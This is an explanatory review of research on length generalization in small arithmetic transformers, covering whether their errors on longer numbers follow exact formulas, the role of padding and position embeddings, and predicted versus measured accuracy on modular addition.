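# Systematic and random errors when arithmetic models meet longer numbers than they were trained on

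## What does it mean for errors on longer numbers to be systematic?

Length extrapolation, also known as length generalization, is the ability to answer correctly on inputs longer than any in the training data. Researchers commonly study it with arithmetic because the rules of addition are short and stay the same for numbers of any length, a simple program can generate as many sums as needed, and each answer is indisputably right or wrong. The models studied are transformers, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and other large language models. Researchers often train small ones from scratch so that they know exactly which sums the training data contained.

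An arithmetic model can add three-digit numbers almost perfectly and still fail on every longer sum. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked in *It Ain't That Bad* whether such failures are just random errors or reflect something the model has learned. The question first needs clarifying, because a trained network is a fixed calculation and it isn't obvious what could be random about it.

### How a transformer adds

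A transformer receives 349 as a sequence of tokens, the units that software splits text into. In most arithmetic experiments, each digit is its own token. A standard tokenizer, however, may split 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2". In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) found that a model trained on 1,000 sums with numbers split this way scored zero on five-digit addition.

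Xu and colleagues write 349 + 705 = 1054 as the string 0034900705450100. The first five digits are one operand (a number to be added) and the next five are the other, both padded with leading zeros. The last six are the answer, padded with leading zeros and then reversed. There is no plus sign because each of their models performs only one operation.

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A 3 in the hundreds column and a 3 in the units column would get identical vectors, so the model usually also receives some information about position. With absolute position embeddings, the model learns a vector for each position in the sequence and adds it to the vector of the digit there. Relative position embeddings depend only on the distance between two tokens. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) review the main variants in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not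 Robustly*. Some add a bias that varies with distance to the score that determines how much one token attends to another, while rotary embeddings rotate the vectors so that the score reflects the distance.

Neither absolute positions nor the distances between tokens determine how a model should handle a longer number. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) point out in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* that with absolute positions, the simplest way to add unpadded three-digit numbers is to pair fixed slots, such as slot 1 with slot 5. The fourth digit of a longer number then falls in slot 4, which held the plus sign in every training example. The distances between matching digits also change. The two units digits are four tokens apart in 349+705 but five apart in 1349+2705, so a model that has learned to look four tokens back picks up the wrong token.

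Each layer updates the vector at each position with information from the positions before it. The last layer outputs the hidden representation, which is 48 numbers long in the addition model of Xu and colleagues. A final matrix turns it into one score *z* for each possible next digit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of digit *k* is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all ten digits. Under greedy decoding, the program takes the most probable digit, appends it to the string and runs the network again for the next one. Training adjusts the weights to give the correct next digit more probability, and neither training nor decoding includes an explicit rule for columns or carrying.

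The answer is written backwards to make this easier. In the normal order, the first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the operands. For example, 499 + 500 begins with a 9, but 499 + 501 begins with a 1. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, prove that any procedure that starts with the highest digit needs access to all the operand digits at the outset, whereas one that starts with the units needs only two digits and a carry at each step. Their small model's accuracy on three-digit sums levelled off slightly above 85 percent in the normal order but was essentially perfect in reverse. Xu and colleagues reached full accuracy in both orders, but the normal order took about 7.44 times as long.

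Reversal doesn't always help, though. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained models to add four numbers at once. The models converged faster with the normal order, and they learned the highest digits first even when they had to write the lowest ones first. Nogueira and colleagues had also found that the normal order worked better for extrapolation. One of their mid-sized models, trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, got 86 percent of 60-digit additions right in the normal order and none in reverse. So a rule that describes the errors under one order need not describe them under the other.

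### The drop beyond the trained length

An input is in-distribution if it is of the same kind as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For a model trained on three-digit sums such as 349 + 705, the sum 350 + 705 is in-distribution even if it never occurred in training. The sum 1349 + 2705 is out-of-distribution because no training operand had a thousands digit.

Nogueira and colleagues gave one of the early reports of how models perform on numbers longer than those they were trained on. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, on numbers of up to 15 digits. At three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, its accuracy on 20-digit numbers was zero. But the largest version, when trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, got 98.8 percent of 60-digit additions right.

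Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in two tasks other than addition. One was parity, which means determining whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and the other was tracking the values of variables through a short program. Fine-tuned models were nearly perfect at the trained lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly beyond them. Increasing model size from 244 million to 64 billion parameters made little difference.

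More results on addition followed in 2023. Lee and colleagues reported that their models did well on the lengths they were trained on and badly on others, even when only one length in the middle of the range was missing from training. Shen and colleagues found that a model trained on up to ten digits left digits out when the operands were longer. Xu and colleagues saw almost 100 percent accuracy on new three-digit sums and zero on longer ones throughout training.

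How much accuracy drops on longer numbers depends on the training setup. By 2024, a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on numbers of up to 40 digits could add 100-digit numbers with more than 98 percent accuracy, though that was the best of ten runs.

All of these figures are exact-match scores, the share of answers in which every digit is right. Exact match is a fair measure of whether a model can add but a poor guide to how it fails, because a 20-digit answer with one wrong digit scores zero, and so does gibberish. Shintani (2026) argues in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* that one held-out score can combine several quite different failures.

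### What "random" can mean for a fixed calculation

Greedy decoding involves no dice. The same weights and the same sum give the same digits every time, right or wrong.

In theory, a model that decodes greedily gives the same answer every time it sees the same problem, but on real hardware the answer can occasionally change. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces most of the variation in commercial services to batching. A server handles many requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which slightly changes the result. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), this can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 32-bit arithmetic brought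 the variance close to zero in its tests. The issue hardly arises for a small model running alone on one machine with fixed settings. A bigger exception is that some researchers don't decode greedily. In the four-number experiments, Zhao and colleagues mostly drew each digit at random according to its probability (with the distribution somewhat sharpened), so some of their models' errors are due to chance in the ordinary sense.

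The JCGM's standard vocabulary of measurement defines systematic error as the part of the error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. A model that uses greedy decoding gives the same answer each time it repeats a sum, so this definition would make all its errors systematic. Distinguishing systematic errors from random ones therefore requires a definition of "random" other than "different on each run".

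The useful comparison is between errors on different sums, and research on schoolchildren offers an older model for it. Brown and Van Lehn built on a catalogue of precisely defined "bugs" in place-value subtraction, which their group had compiled from the work of thousands of students. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will answer 52 − 17 with 45. Anyone who knows the bug can predict that the same pupil will answer 83 − 29 with 66.

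Here, an error is systematic if a stated rule predicts it from the input. It is random if no short rule predicts it better than a noise rate such as "two percent of digits come out wrong". The rule must be short because a list of all 10,000 wrong answers in a test set would predict those answers perfectly but would not help predict errors on new sums.

A single good rule is enough to show that errors are systematic, whereas calling them random only means that nobody has found the rule yet. Average accuracy can hide such a rule. Anil and colleagues trained a model on 30-bit strings containing between 10 and 20 ones, then tested it outside that range. Its average accuracy was about 50 percent, the same as guessing, but it was nearly always right at some counts of ones and always wrong at others. When a string had many more 1s than 0s, or the reverse, the model tended to give one fixed answer.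 The correct answer flips with every additional 1, so the fixed answer was right at one count and wrong at the next.

### Which sums, which digit, which wrong value

A rule about errors can fix three different things, and papers that use the word "systematic" don't always mean the same one.

A rule that describes systematic errors can predict which inputs fail, such as every sum with a four-digit operand, or sums with a long carry chain (a run of columns that a carry has to pass through, as in 999 + 1). It can also predict which digit is wrong. The most demanding kind of rule predicts what the model writes instead of the right answer, because a rule that gives the exact output for every sum also predicts which sums fail and where.

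Suppose a model trained on three-digit sums answers 4218 + 3561 with 2779 instead of 7779, 4219 + 3561 with 9780 instead of 7780, and 4220 + 3561 with 5781 instead of 7781. If it gets the last three digits right and the thousands digit wrong in a thousand such sums, the position of the error is completely systematic. The value of the wrong digit may still be random. If the operands don't help predict it, and all nine wrong digits appear equally often, the best possible guess is right one time in nine.

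The reverse can also happen. A model might occasionally drop a carry on sums that have nothing visible in common. Each time, its answer is too small by exactly one unit in the next column, but nobody can predict which sums it will get wrong. We can't properly answer whether such errors are "systematic" without specifying in what respect.

Two models trained in the same way but from different seeds, the random starting points of training runs, might each follow a strict rule, but not the same one. In that case, we could predict a model's errors only after examining that model. If the rule holds across seeds, it comes from the training data and the architecture, and someone could in principle write it down before training starts.

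The random seed strongly affects accuracy beyond the trained length. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models on reversed addition from hundreds of seeds, with sums of up to 35 digits, and tested them at 40. At many model sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that extrapolated well and one that did poorly. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained addition alongside longer related tasks and got noticeably different results across five seeds, even with identical data. Both papers' results show differences in how often models fail. Two models that both score zero may give the same wrong answers or entirely different ones, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

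### Tests

The most direct test of whether errors are systematic is to write down a wrong formula and count how often the model's output matches it. Xu and colleagues did this with a formula that drops the digits beyond the trained length. Chance is unlikely to explain frequent matches, because a random guess at a four-digit answer would match only about once in 10,000 tries. The count should leave out sums for which the formula gives the correct answer, since a model that can add would match it there too.

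Measuring the error rate at each digit position is a less demanding test, and it can reveal a pattern in where errors occur even when the wrong digits look random. A model that guesses digits at random gets 90 percent of them wrong, so a 90 percent error rate at a position means the model has learned nothing useful there. However, pooling results from several models can hide the pattern. When Zhou and colleagues combined their runs on 100-digit sums, errors were spread about evenly across positions, but some individual checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) had errors at specific positions. They concluded that their best type of model made no systematic errors, which is a reasonable description of the pooled data but perhaps not of every checkpoint.

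Adding targeted training data can test a proposed cause of an error. If a model fails because its training lacked a certain kind of example, adding such examples should change the error, and adding the same number of irrelevant ones should not. Shintani's experiments include this control. One model gets extra sums chosen to correct a suspected misreading of carries, and another gets the same amount of extra data as duplicates. Without this comparison, any improvement might just come from more training.

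Measuring agreement across runs requires comparing the wrong answers themselves, sum by sum. If two models each fail on 40 percent of the test and their failures are unrelated, they will both fail on about 16 percent of it. An overlap well above that means some sums are harder for both models, so a rule already governs which sums fail. Identical wrong digits on those sums would be much stronger evidence that the training recipe, not the random seed, determines the error.

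## What does a model trained on three-digit sums answer for four-digit ones?

Xu and colleagues trained a small model on three-digit addition, and it answered a four-digit sum as if the thousands digits weren't there. For 1349 + 2705 it gave 1054, which is 349 + 705, instead of 4054. Their multiplication model made the same kind of mistake. It correctly gave 32,768 for 128 × 256, but gave the same answer for 3128 × 4256, which is 13,312,768.

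A 2023 paper introduced the idea that a transformer's wrong answers on longer numbers can follow an exact formula. How widely the formula applies depends a good deal on how the paper's training data was set up.

### The experiment

Both models are GPTs, a common type of transformer, trained from random initial weights. The addition model has three layers and uses vectors of 48 numbers, which gives about 83,000 weights by the usual estimate (12 × layers × vector length²). The multiplication model has six layers and uses vectors of 192 numbers, which gives about 2.7 million weights.

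The training operands ranged from 0 to 999, which gives a million possible pairs. The addition model was trained on 10,000 of them, or one percent, and the multiplication model on 50,000. The in-distribution test used another 10,000 pairs from the same range, none of them in the training set. The out-of-distribution test used 10,000 pairs of longer numbers, with up to five digits. The training operands were padded with leading zeros to leave room for these, so their thousands and ten-thousands digits were always 0.

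Multiplication turned out like addition, with near-perfect accuracy at the trained length and zero on longer numbers.

### A formula for the wrong answers

To find out what the models were doing instead, Xu and colleagues ran them on every pair of numbers below 10,000, which makes 100 million questions. They compared the addition model's outputs with

(a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000)

where a mod 1000 is the remainder after dividing a by 1000, in other words its last three digits. For the multiplication model, they replaced the plus sign with a multiplication sign. The outputs were identical to the formula over the whole grid.

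The formula gives the right answer for the one million of those pairs in which both numbers are below 1000. For addition, it gives the wrong answer for all of the other 99 million, in which at least one number is 1000 or more.

The two numbers can be written as a = 1000A + a₀ and b = 1000B + b₀, where a₀ and b₀ are their last three digits. The model outputs a₀ + b₀, which is 1000(A + B) less than the true sum. This shortfall can't be zero if either number has a fourth digit, which is why accuracy was exactly zero. It is also a multiple of 1000, so the last three digits of the answer are always right. The same is true of products, where the shortfall is 1000(A·b₀ + B·a₀) + 1,000,000·A·B; for example, 32,768 and 13,312,768 both end in 768.

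The paper states the rule in terms of equivalence classes. For a number p, the class of a pair (a, b) is

[(a, b)]ₚ = {(x, y) : x ≡ a (mod p), y ≡ b (mod p)}

The sign ≡ means that two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by p. With p = 1000, the class of (349, 705) contains a hundred pairs on the grid, including (1349, 705), (349, 2705) and (9349, 9705). Only (349, 705) has both numbers below 1000, and the model gives its answer for the other 99 pairs too. Xu and colleagues call this equivalence generalization.

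The model drops the thousands digits of the operands but still writes down the carry from the hundreds column, so the thousands digit of its answer can only be 0 or 1. If the remaining digits are 349 and 705, for example, it answers 1054. Ordinary arithmetic modulo 1000 would drop the carry too and give 54.

The paper is fairly positive about this result, as its title suggests, because the model has applied something it did learn, even though the output is wrong. Someone relying on the model may see it differently, because although the last three digits are reliable, nothing about the answer 1054 indicates that it is wrong.

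### What happens inside the model

Greedy decoding outputs only the most probable digit, so the model could give the same answer to 349 + 705 and 1349 + 2705 even if a digit had a probability of 99 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second. Xu and colleagues therefore examined the probabilities. They took 349 + 705 and 128 + 256, added a thousands digit to the first operand, then to the second, then to both, and plotted the probability of every possible next digit at each position. The probabilities barely changed, and a check over the whole grid gave similar results. The model is about as confident in answering 1054 to the longer sum as to the short one.

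They also looked one step further back, at the hidden representation. For each pair on the grid, they took the 48 numbers at the last digit of the input and reduced them to three with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. They coloured each point by the units digit of the true sum. In the untrained model, the colours were mixed together. They were more orderly at 14 percent test accuracy and more orderly still at 51 percent, and at 100 percent each colour had its own region.

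The picture is good evidence that the representations become organised during training, and that four-digit inputs end up inside the same structure as three-digit ones. It's weaker evidence for the formula. The model writes the units digit first, so it uses the vector at the end of the input to choose that digit. Any model that gets units digits right would have to separate the points in this way. Thousands digits have no effect on the units digit of a sum, so a model that could add numbers of any length might well produce the same picture.

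The model's internal representation may still contain information about the thousands digit, even though the probabilities stay steady. The final matrix turns 48 numbers into ten scores, so the representation can change in at least 38 independent directions without changing any score, and the information could lie in one of those. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the model doesn't use the thousands digit in its answer.

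### Holding other columns at zero

If the model ignores the thousands digit because that digit never varied in training, it should also ignore any other digit that never varied. Xu and colleagues tested this with two variants of the training data, one in which the units digit of every operand was 0, as in 340 + 210, and one in which the tens digit was always 0, as in 307 + 205. They then tested the models on numbers with other digits in those places.

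Both models were again 100 percent accurate on the kind of numbers they had trained on and 0 percent accurate on the rest. Their wrong answers matched new formulas, which round away the units digit in the first case and blank out the tens digit in the second:

| Column always 0 in training | Test sum | Sum the formula computes | Formula's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 1349 + 2705 | 349 + 705 | 1054 | 4054 |
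| Units | 347 + 215 | 340 + 210 | 550 | 562 |
| Tens | 347 + 215 | 307 + 205 | 512 | 562 |

The three formulas all express the same rule, which is to set every digit to 0 if its column was constant during training, then add. A carry into such a column still appears in the answer. In the last row, the tens digit is only the carry from 7 + 5, just as the thousands digit in the first row is only a carry.

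The variants are arguably more informative than the main result, because their test numbers are the same length as the training numbers. A model trained only on sums like 340 + 210, where every number ends in 0, fails on 347 + 215. So in these models, the failure on longer numbers looks like one case of a more general failure on any nonzero digit in a position that was always 0 in training.

The variants leave open whether "ignores" is the right word, because the constant was 0 each time, and ignoring a digit gives the same answer as treating it as 0. If the thousands digit of both operands had always been 5 in training, a model that ignores the column would answer 1349 + 2705 as if it were 5349 + 5705. Testing a model trained this way would show whether it treats the digit as the constant from its training data or as zero.

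The original formula needed no change in the remaining checks. A model that wrote its answers in the normal order made the same errors as one that wrote them in reverse. Models tested on numbers of up to a million and ten million also made the same errors, though these runs presumably used more padding, since such numbers don't fit into five slots. For all three model sizes checked, with 20,000 or 50,000 training sums, agreement between the formula and the outputs on longer numbers climbed towards 100 percent as training went on. The models therefore acquire the rule along with the ability to add.

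Networks of different sizes can't have the same starting weights, so their agreement suggests that the rule also holds across seeds. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) describes an older type of network whose errors did depend on the seed. It often failed to multiply single-digit numbers with many leading zeros. One such model got 38 of the 100 possible pairs wrong, and models from different seeds failed on different pairs.

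### Has anyone replicated it?

The closest replication, *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), has the same lead author. They trained somewhat larger models, with six layers and vectors of 384 numbers, on at least 100,000 sums each. This time the input included a plus sign and an equals sign. The longest operands in training had four, five, six or seven digits, depending on the model.

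For addition, the formula predicted the models' answers very accurately. All the models scored zero on numbers longer than those they had trained on, up to nine digits. Against the formula, with 1000 replaced by the appropriate power of ten, the same models scored 100 percent in nearly every case. The exception was a model trained only on sums in which both operands had exactly four digits. It still agreed with the formula on 99.5 to 99.7 percent of longer sums, but it got only about 72 percent of three-digit sums right. The leading slot of an operand had never held a 0 in its training, so 0 was the unfamiliar symbol there. Oddly, it had no such trouble with one-digit and two-digit sums.

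The results for multiplication were less regular. For each of four models, the table gives ordinary accuracy at the longest trained length in the second column and, in the last two, how often the output agreed with the formula on longer numbers.

| Digits in training | Accuracy at longest trained length | Agreement one digit further | Agreement at nine digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 93.0% | 77.7% |
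| 2 | 99.4% | 98.1% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 80.5% | 75.6% | 66.9% |

The last model never fully learned to multiply four-digit numbers, which explains much of its low agreement with the formula. The first model was perfect on two-digit products, so incomplete learning can't explain why its agreement fell steadily as the numbers got longer. Digits that have no effect under the formula must have affected some of its answers, and more of them as the number of unfamiliar digits grew. For multiplication, then, the formula is a good approximation that gets worse as the numbers get longer than those in training. The perfect match in the 2023 paper was partly due to that particular model and to a test that stopped at four digits.

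Work from outside the group also provides some support. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) trained a model with absolute position embeddings on five-digit numbers, again with a fixed block of slots for each operand, and the model's accuracy dropped sharply at six digits. This confirms the failure, but accuracy can't show whether the wrong answers were the ones the formula predicts. Shintani comes closer to testing the formula, finding that tiny GPTs treat a new top digit in the answer as a carry flag.

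### How much depends on the padding?

Every model that matches the formula was trained on operands with leading zeros. The addition model receives 1349 + 2705 as 0134902705, so the first operand's thousands digit, 1, is in slot 2. All 10,000 training sums used the position vector for slot 2, and many had a 1 in other slots, but none had a 1 in slot 2.

Without padding, a longer number changes the input much more than that, because the extra digit moves everything after it into different slots. There is no reason to expect a model to discard exactly the thousands digits in that case. None of the variants in the 2023 paper removes the padding, so we can't tell from that study how much of the result depends on it. In the follow-up, Xu and colleagues list training without padding among the open problems and note that such choices can strongly affect how a model generalises.

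Lee and colleagues trained one model, without padding, on numbers of up to three digits in a format called a detailed scratchpad. The model first copies the operands as lists of digits and then adds them column by column, so its output shows which numbers it is adding. For 8465 + 3541, it copied 846 and 351 and added them correctly, giving 1197. The right answer is 12,006. A model that ignored the thousands digits would have computed 465 + 541 and answered 1006.

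This model also turns a four-digit problem into a three-digit one, but it loses different digits. Lee and colleagues write that it "randomly drops a single digit" from each number, but their examples give some reason to doubt that the choice is random. In the other example where the model copies out the operands itself, it turns 1946 and 3598 into 194 and 358. In both examples, the first operand loses its last digit and the second loses its third. Two examples aren't enough to establish a rule, and the second came after a worked example in the prompt. It would be easy to check a few thousand more.

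The rule, whatever it is, depends on the prompt's format. When the prompt already contained correct copies of 8465 and 3541, the model added 846 and 354, this time dropping the last digit of both numbers. When the prompt contained every intermediate step and the model only had to write the result, it wrote 1206 instead of 12006.

In the follow-up study, the padded models trained on sums with at least one four-digit operand got 100 percent of one-, two- and three-digit sums right. Padding puts more zeros in front of shorter numbers, and these models had seen zeros in those positions during training. By contrast, Lee and colleagues trained an unpadded model without two-digit numbers, and it couldn't add them. The experiments differ in other ways, such as the amount of training data, so padding may not be the whole explanation. That explanation does fit Shintani's result, where the model's accuracy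 drops sharply when the layout changes but the numbers stay the same.

Position information matters too. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) analyzes the errors of a model that can extend addition from five digits to 20. The model's wrong answers usually miss only a few digits, mostly the first and second, so it clearly uses the digits beyond the fifth. If it ignored them, it would get about 15 digits of a 20-digit sum wrong.

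A model can extrapolate without padding. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), a type of model that could already handle longer sums did moderately worse without the padding zeros, but it still handled a larger number of operands well. For models that do fail, however, padding seems to make the errors so regular. It gives each column its own position, and only then can the network disregard "the column that was always 0". An unpadded model may still make systematic errors, but they would follow a different formula.

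### From tiny models to large ones

Xu and colleagues suggest that their results may apply to large language models, because the formula held at all three model sizes they tried and Anil and colleagues had found that larger models were no better at extrapolating. The three sizes are weak evidence for this, since Xu and colleagues' multiplication model is more than 20,000 times smaller than the largest model Anil and colleagues studied. The finding that size doesn't improve accuracy is also little evidence that larger models' wrong answers follow the same formula.

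More fundamentally, large language models don't meet the condition that produces the errors. Their training text contains numbers of many different lengths, hardly any with leading zeros, and a given digit can appear almost anywhere in the input, so no column is always 0. Lee and colleagues, whose models were also small, were more cautious and said it was uncertain whether all their findings would carry over to the models people use in practice.

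In a conference talk in August 2024, Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only arithmetic. They said it was hard to define what counts as in-distribution for natural language, and that establishing clear equivalence relations there might take much more work. The finding most likely to carry over to language is probably the general rule that a model disregards whatever never varied in its training data. To test that rule on a large model, researchers would need to know what never varied, which is trivial to determine for 10,000 generated sums but very hard for a large part of the internet.

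## Why would a network ignore digits it was never trained on?

The models in the previous section treated a digit as 0 whenever its column had always been 0 in training. In their follow-up paper, Xu and colleagues try to explain this by working out what a transformer can learn about each column of a sum. Their theory predicts the wrong answers of models with absolute position embeddings very well. It does less well for relative embeddings, and its proof depends on an assumption about training that they do little to defend.

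### One column at a time

Number the columns from the right, so that a₁ and b₁ are the units digits of the operands, and write kᵢ for the carry out of column i (with k₀ = 0). Each digit of the answer is then

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + kᵢ₋₁) mod 10

and the carry kᵢ is 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + kᵢ₋₁ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

A model with absolute position embeddings has a separate vector for each position, so it has to learn the rule for each column separately, even though the rule is the same in every column. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* has some evidence for this from addition without carries, where 99 and 45 make 34. Models with absolute embeddings, trained on five digits, got 5.3 percent of six-digit problems right and no ten-digit ones, so carrying can't be the main obstacle. On the longer problems, they mostly got the five leftmost digits right, which are the positions covered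 in training under that paper's layout.

Now suppose that the longer operand in every training sum has exactly four digits, and that someone asks the model for 11234 + 15678. The theory predicts this:

| Column | Digits to add | Digit pairs in training | Predicted digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 8 | All | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 + 7, plus carry | All | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 + 6, plus carry | All | 9 | 9 |
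| 4 | 1 + 5 | All except 0 and 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 + 1 | Only 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 |

In column 5, the answer digit in training was never anything but the carry from column 4, so it was always 0 or 1. In the columns above that, it was always 0. The model therefore answers 6912 instead of 26,912. For training sums with n digits, the same reasoning gives the formula

(a mod 10^n) + (b mod 10^n)

As with three digits, the answer is too small by 10^n·(A + B), where A and B are what remains of the operands after removing their last n digits. The error is therefore at least 10^n on every longer input. Xu and colleagues state the result for unlimited training, so more training on the same kind of sums shouldn't help.

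The derivation assumes that training inputs were padded, so that the higher columns held zeros. Without padding, a longer input can reach slots whose position vectors were never used in training. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, studied this situation by training a one-layer model on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed number of places back. With absolute embeddings, its accuracy on longer sequences fell to about 7 percent, where guessing gives 5 percent, and its attention stayed fixed on a position inside the trained range. This failure also has a pattern, but a different one from dropping the top digits.

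### When only distances count

With relative embeddings, the attention score between two tokens stays the same when both move by the same number of positions. This property is called shift invariance or translation invariance. If a model adds the digits in column 3 by attending to tokens fixed distances back, it can use the same rule in column 30.

Addition suits such a model because a carry rarely depends on distant columns. Two digits that add up to 10 or more always produce a carry, and two that add up to 8 or less never do. If they add up to exactly 9, they produce a carry only when they receive one from the column to their right. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that a model trained on n digits can apply a rule for a window of n columns (the current one and the n − 1 to its right) anywhere in a longer number.

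The window fails if each of the lower columns in it adds up to 9 and a carry comes in from the column to their right. For example, a model trained on three digits gets 1445 + 2557 wrong. The units produce a carry, which passes through the tens and the hundreds because 4 + 5 = 9 in both. The window for the thousands digit doesn't include the units, so the model misses the carry and answers 3002 instead of 4002.

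They put the probability of failure on longer numbers at less than 1/10^(n−1). Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs add up to 9, so this is the probability that n − 1 given columns all do. But that is the probability for a single digit of the answer, and a long answer has many digits. An N-digit sum has N − n + 1 places where an unseen carry could start, and 45 of the hundred digit pairs produce one. With random digits, the expected number of such errors per sum is

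0.45 × (N − n + 1) / 10^(n−1)

The bound therefore holds for whole sums with one extra digit, but not with two. A model trained on three-digit numbers and tested on 100-digit numbers would make an average of 0.44 of these errors per sum and get about 36 percent of the sums wrong, compared with the stated bound of 1 percent.

Correcting the bound still leaves most observed failures unexplained. For a model trained on five digits and tested on 20, the corrected bound is about 0.07 percent. The best average accuracy that *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* reports for that test is 21.3 percent, so 79 percent of the answers were wrong. In a separate analysis of a model that got 57 percent right, nearly all the failures involved at least three carries, at least two of them in a row. Longer runs of carries made no further difference. By the window argument, a model that has seen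 five columns should handle a run of two carries.

One reason may be that shift invariance preserves the ranking of the scores but not how much attention a token receives. Attention weights add up to 1, so every extra token takes a little attention away from the right token. In the copying task of Singh and colleagues, a model with rotary embeddings always attended most to the correct distance, but its accuracy fell from 100 to 83 percent as the sequences grew to 48 tokens.

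The argument also requires matching digits to be the same distance apart in every column, which depends on how the sum is written. Xu and colleagues write the operands normally and the answer in reverse, so 349 + 705 becomes 349+705=4501. The answer's units digit is two tokens after the matching digit of the second operand, but the distance is four for the tens and six for the hundreds. Reversing the operands as well makes the distance four in every column, but it becomes five for four-digit numbers. Also padding all numbers to a fixed width would keep the distance the same for numbers of different lengths.

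Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, tested addition with reversed operands and no padding. Their model with ordinary relative embeddings learned four-digit addition but failed at five digits. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, prove a related limit. A single attention head that uses only relative positions and has one preferred distance can't follow a target whose distance keeps growing. Their theorem doesn't cover addition, where the relevant tokens depend on content as well as position, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that addition must fail.

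Xu and colleagues ran no experiments with relative embeddings and instead cite earlier successes. Those successes show that some models can extend addition to longer numbers, but they only weakly support the specific window and failure rate in the theorem.

Multiplication gains less from shift invariance because its columns require different calculations. Before carrying, the second column of a product is a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, and the third is a₁b₃ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₁. Each further column adds another product and pairs digits from further apart. A model trained on three-digit operands has never had to add four products in one column. Carrying works the same way in every column, but the result is only right if the column totals are.

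This explanation is probably also incomplete. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, models with relative embeddings that could multiply five-digit numbers by one digit got at most 12.2 percent right at six digits and none at seven. Multiplying by one digit takes only one product per column, so it should be fairly easy to extend. The models may have failed because the multiplier stays in one place, so its distance from the current column changes even though the calculation doesn't.

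### Modulo 100 and modulo 101

The theory is more convincing on modular addition, where the model gives only the remainder after the sum is divided by a modulus p. Xu and colleagues wanted to explain why models could handle longer numbers modulo 100 but not modulo 101. The earlier work they cite wasn't a clean comparison because its models never learned addition modulo 101, even at the trained length. Xu and colleagues' own models learned both tasks on four-digit numbers.

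Adding 11,234 and 15,678 gives 26,912, while dropping the leading 1 from each number first gives 6,912. Both sums equal 12 modulo 100, but modulo 101 the true sum is 46 and the truncated sum is 44. The model ignores the same digits in both tasks, and this causes an error only modulo 101, because 10,000 is a multiple of 100 but leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. Dropping the two leading 1s therefore makes the answer modulo 101 too small by 2.

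This also gives a formula for accuracy. The truncated answer is right exactly when the missing part, 10^n·(A + B), is a multiple of p. Let p′ be p divided by the greatest common divisor of p and 10^n. The condition is then that A + B is a multiple of p′, which is true for about one pair in p′:

accuracy ≈ 1/p′ = gcd(p, 10^n) / p

If the test numbers are too short for A + B to reach p′, the accuracy is 0. For numbers with m digits, the largest possible A + B is 2 × (10^(m−n) − 1), so A + B can reach p′ only if m is at least n + log₁₀(p′/2 + 1).

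The table compares the accuracy this formula predicts with the measured accuracy of models with absolute embeddings, trained on four-digit sums. All figures are percentages, with the prediction first.

| Modulus | 5 digits | 6 digits | 7 to 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 / 99.3 | 100 / 92.0 | 100 / 91.4–95.2 |
| 51 | 0 / 0.3 | 1.96 / 1.8 | 1.96 / 1.6–1.9 |
| 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
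| 101 | 0 / 0.0 | 0.99 / 1.2 | 0.99 / 0.9–1.1 |
| 150 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 33.3 / 33.6 | 33.3 / 32.3–33.7 |
| 151 | 0 / 0.0 | 0.66 / 0.6 | 0.66 / 0.6–0.7 |
| 200 | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 98.9 | 100 / 93.5–94.1 |
| 201 | 0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0.0 | 0.50 / 0.4–0.5 |

The match is close, but some rows are much stronger evidence than others. The 1 percent accuracy at six digits and beyond is weak evidence, because a model that guessed at random modulo 101 would also be right about 1 percent of the time. The zeros are more informative, because guessing would give about 100 correct answers in a test of 10,000 five-digit sums, and the model got essentially none. For modulus 201, the formula even predicts that accuracy stays at zero for six digits, where A + B can't exceed 198, and rises at seven. Modulus 150 is probably the best evidence, since guessing would be right less than 1 percent of the time and the model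 was right a third of the time.

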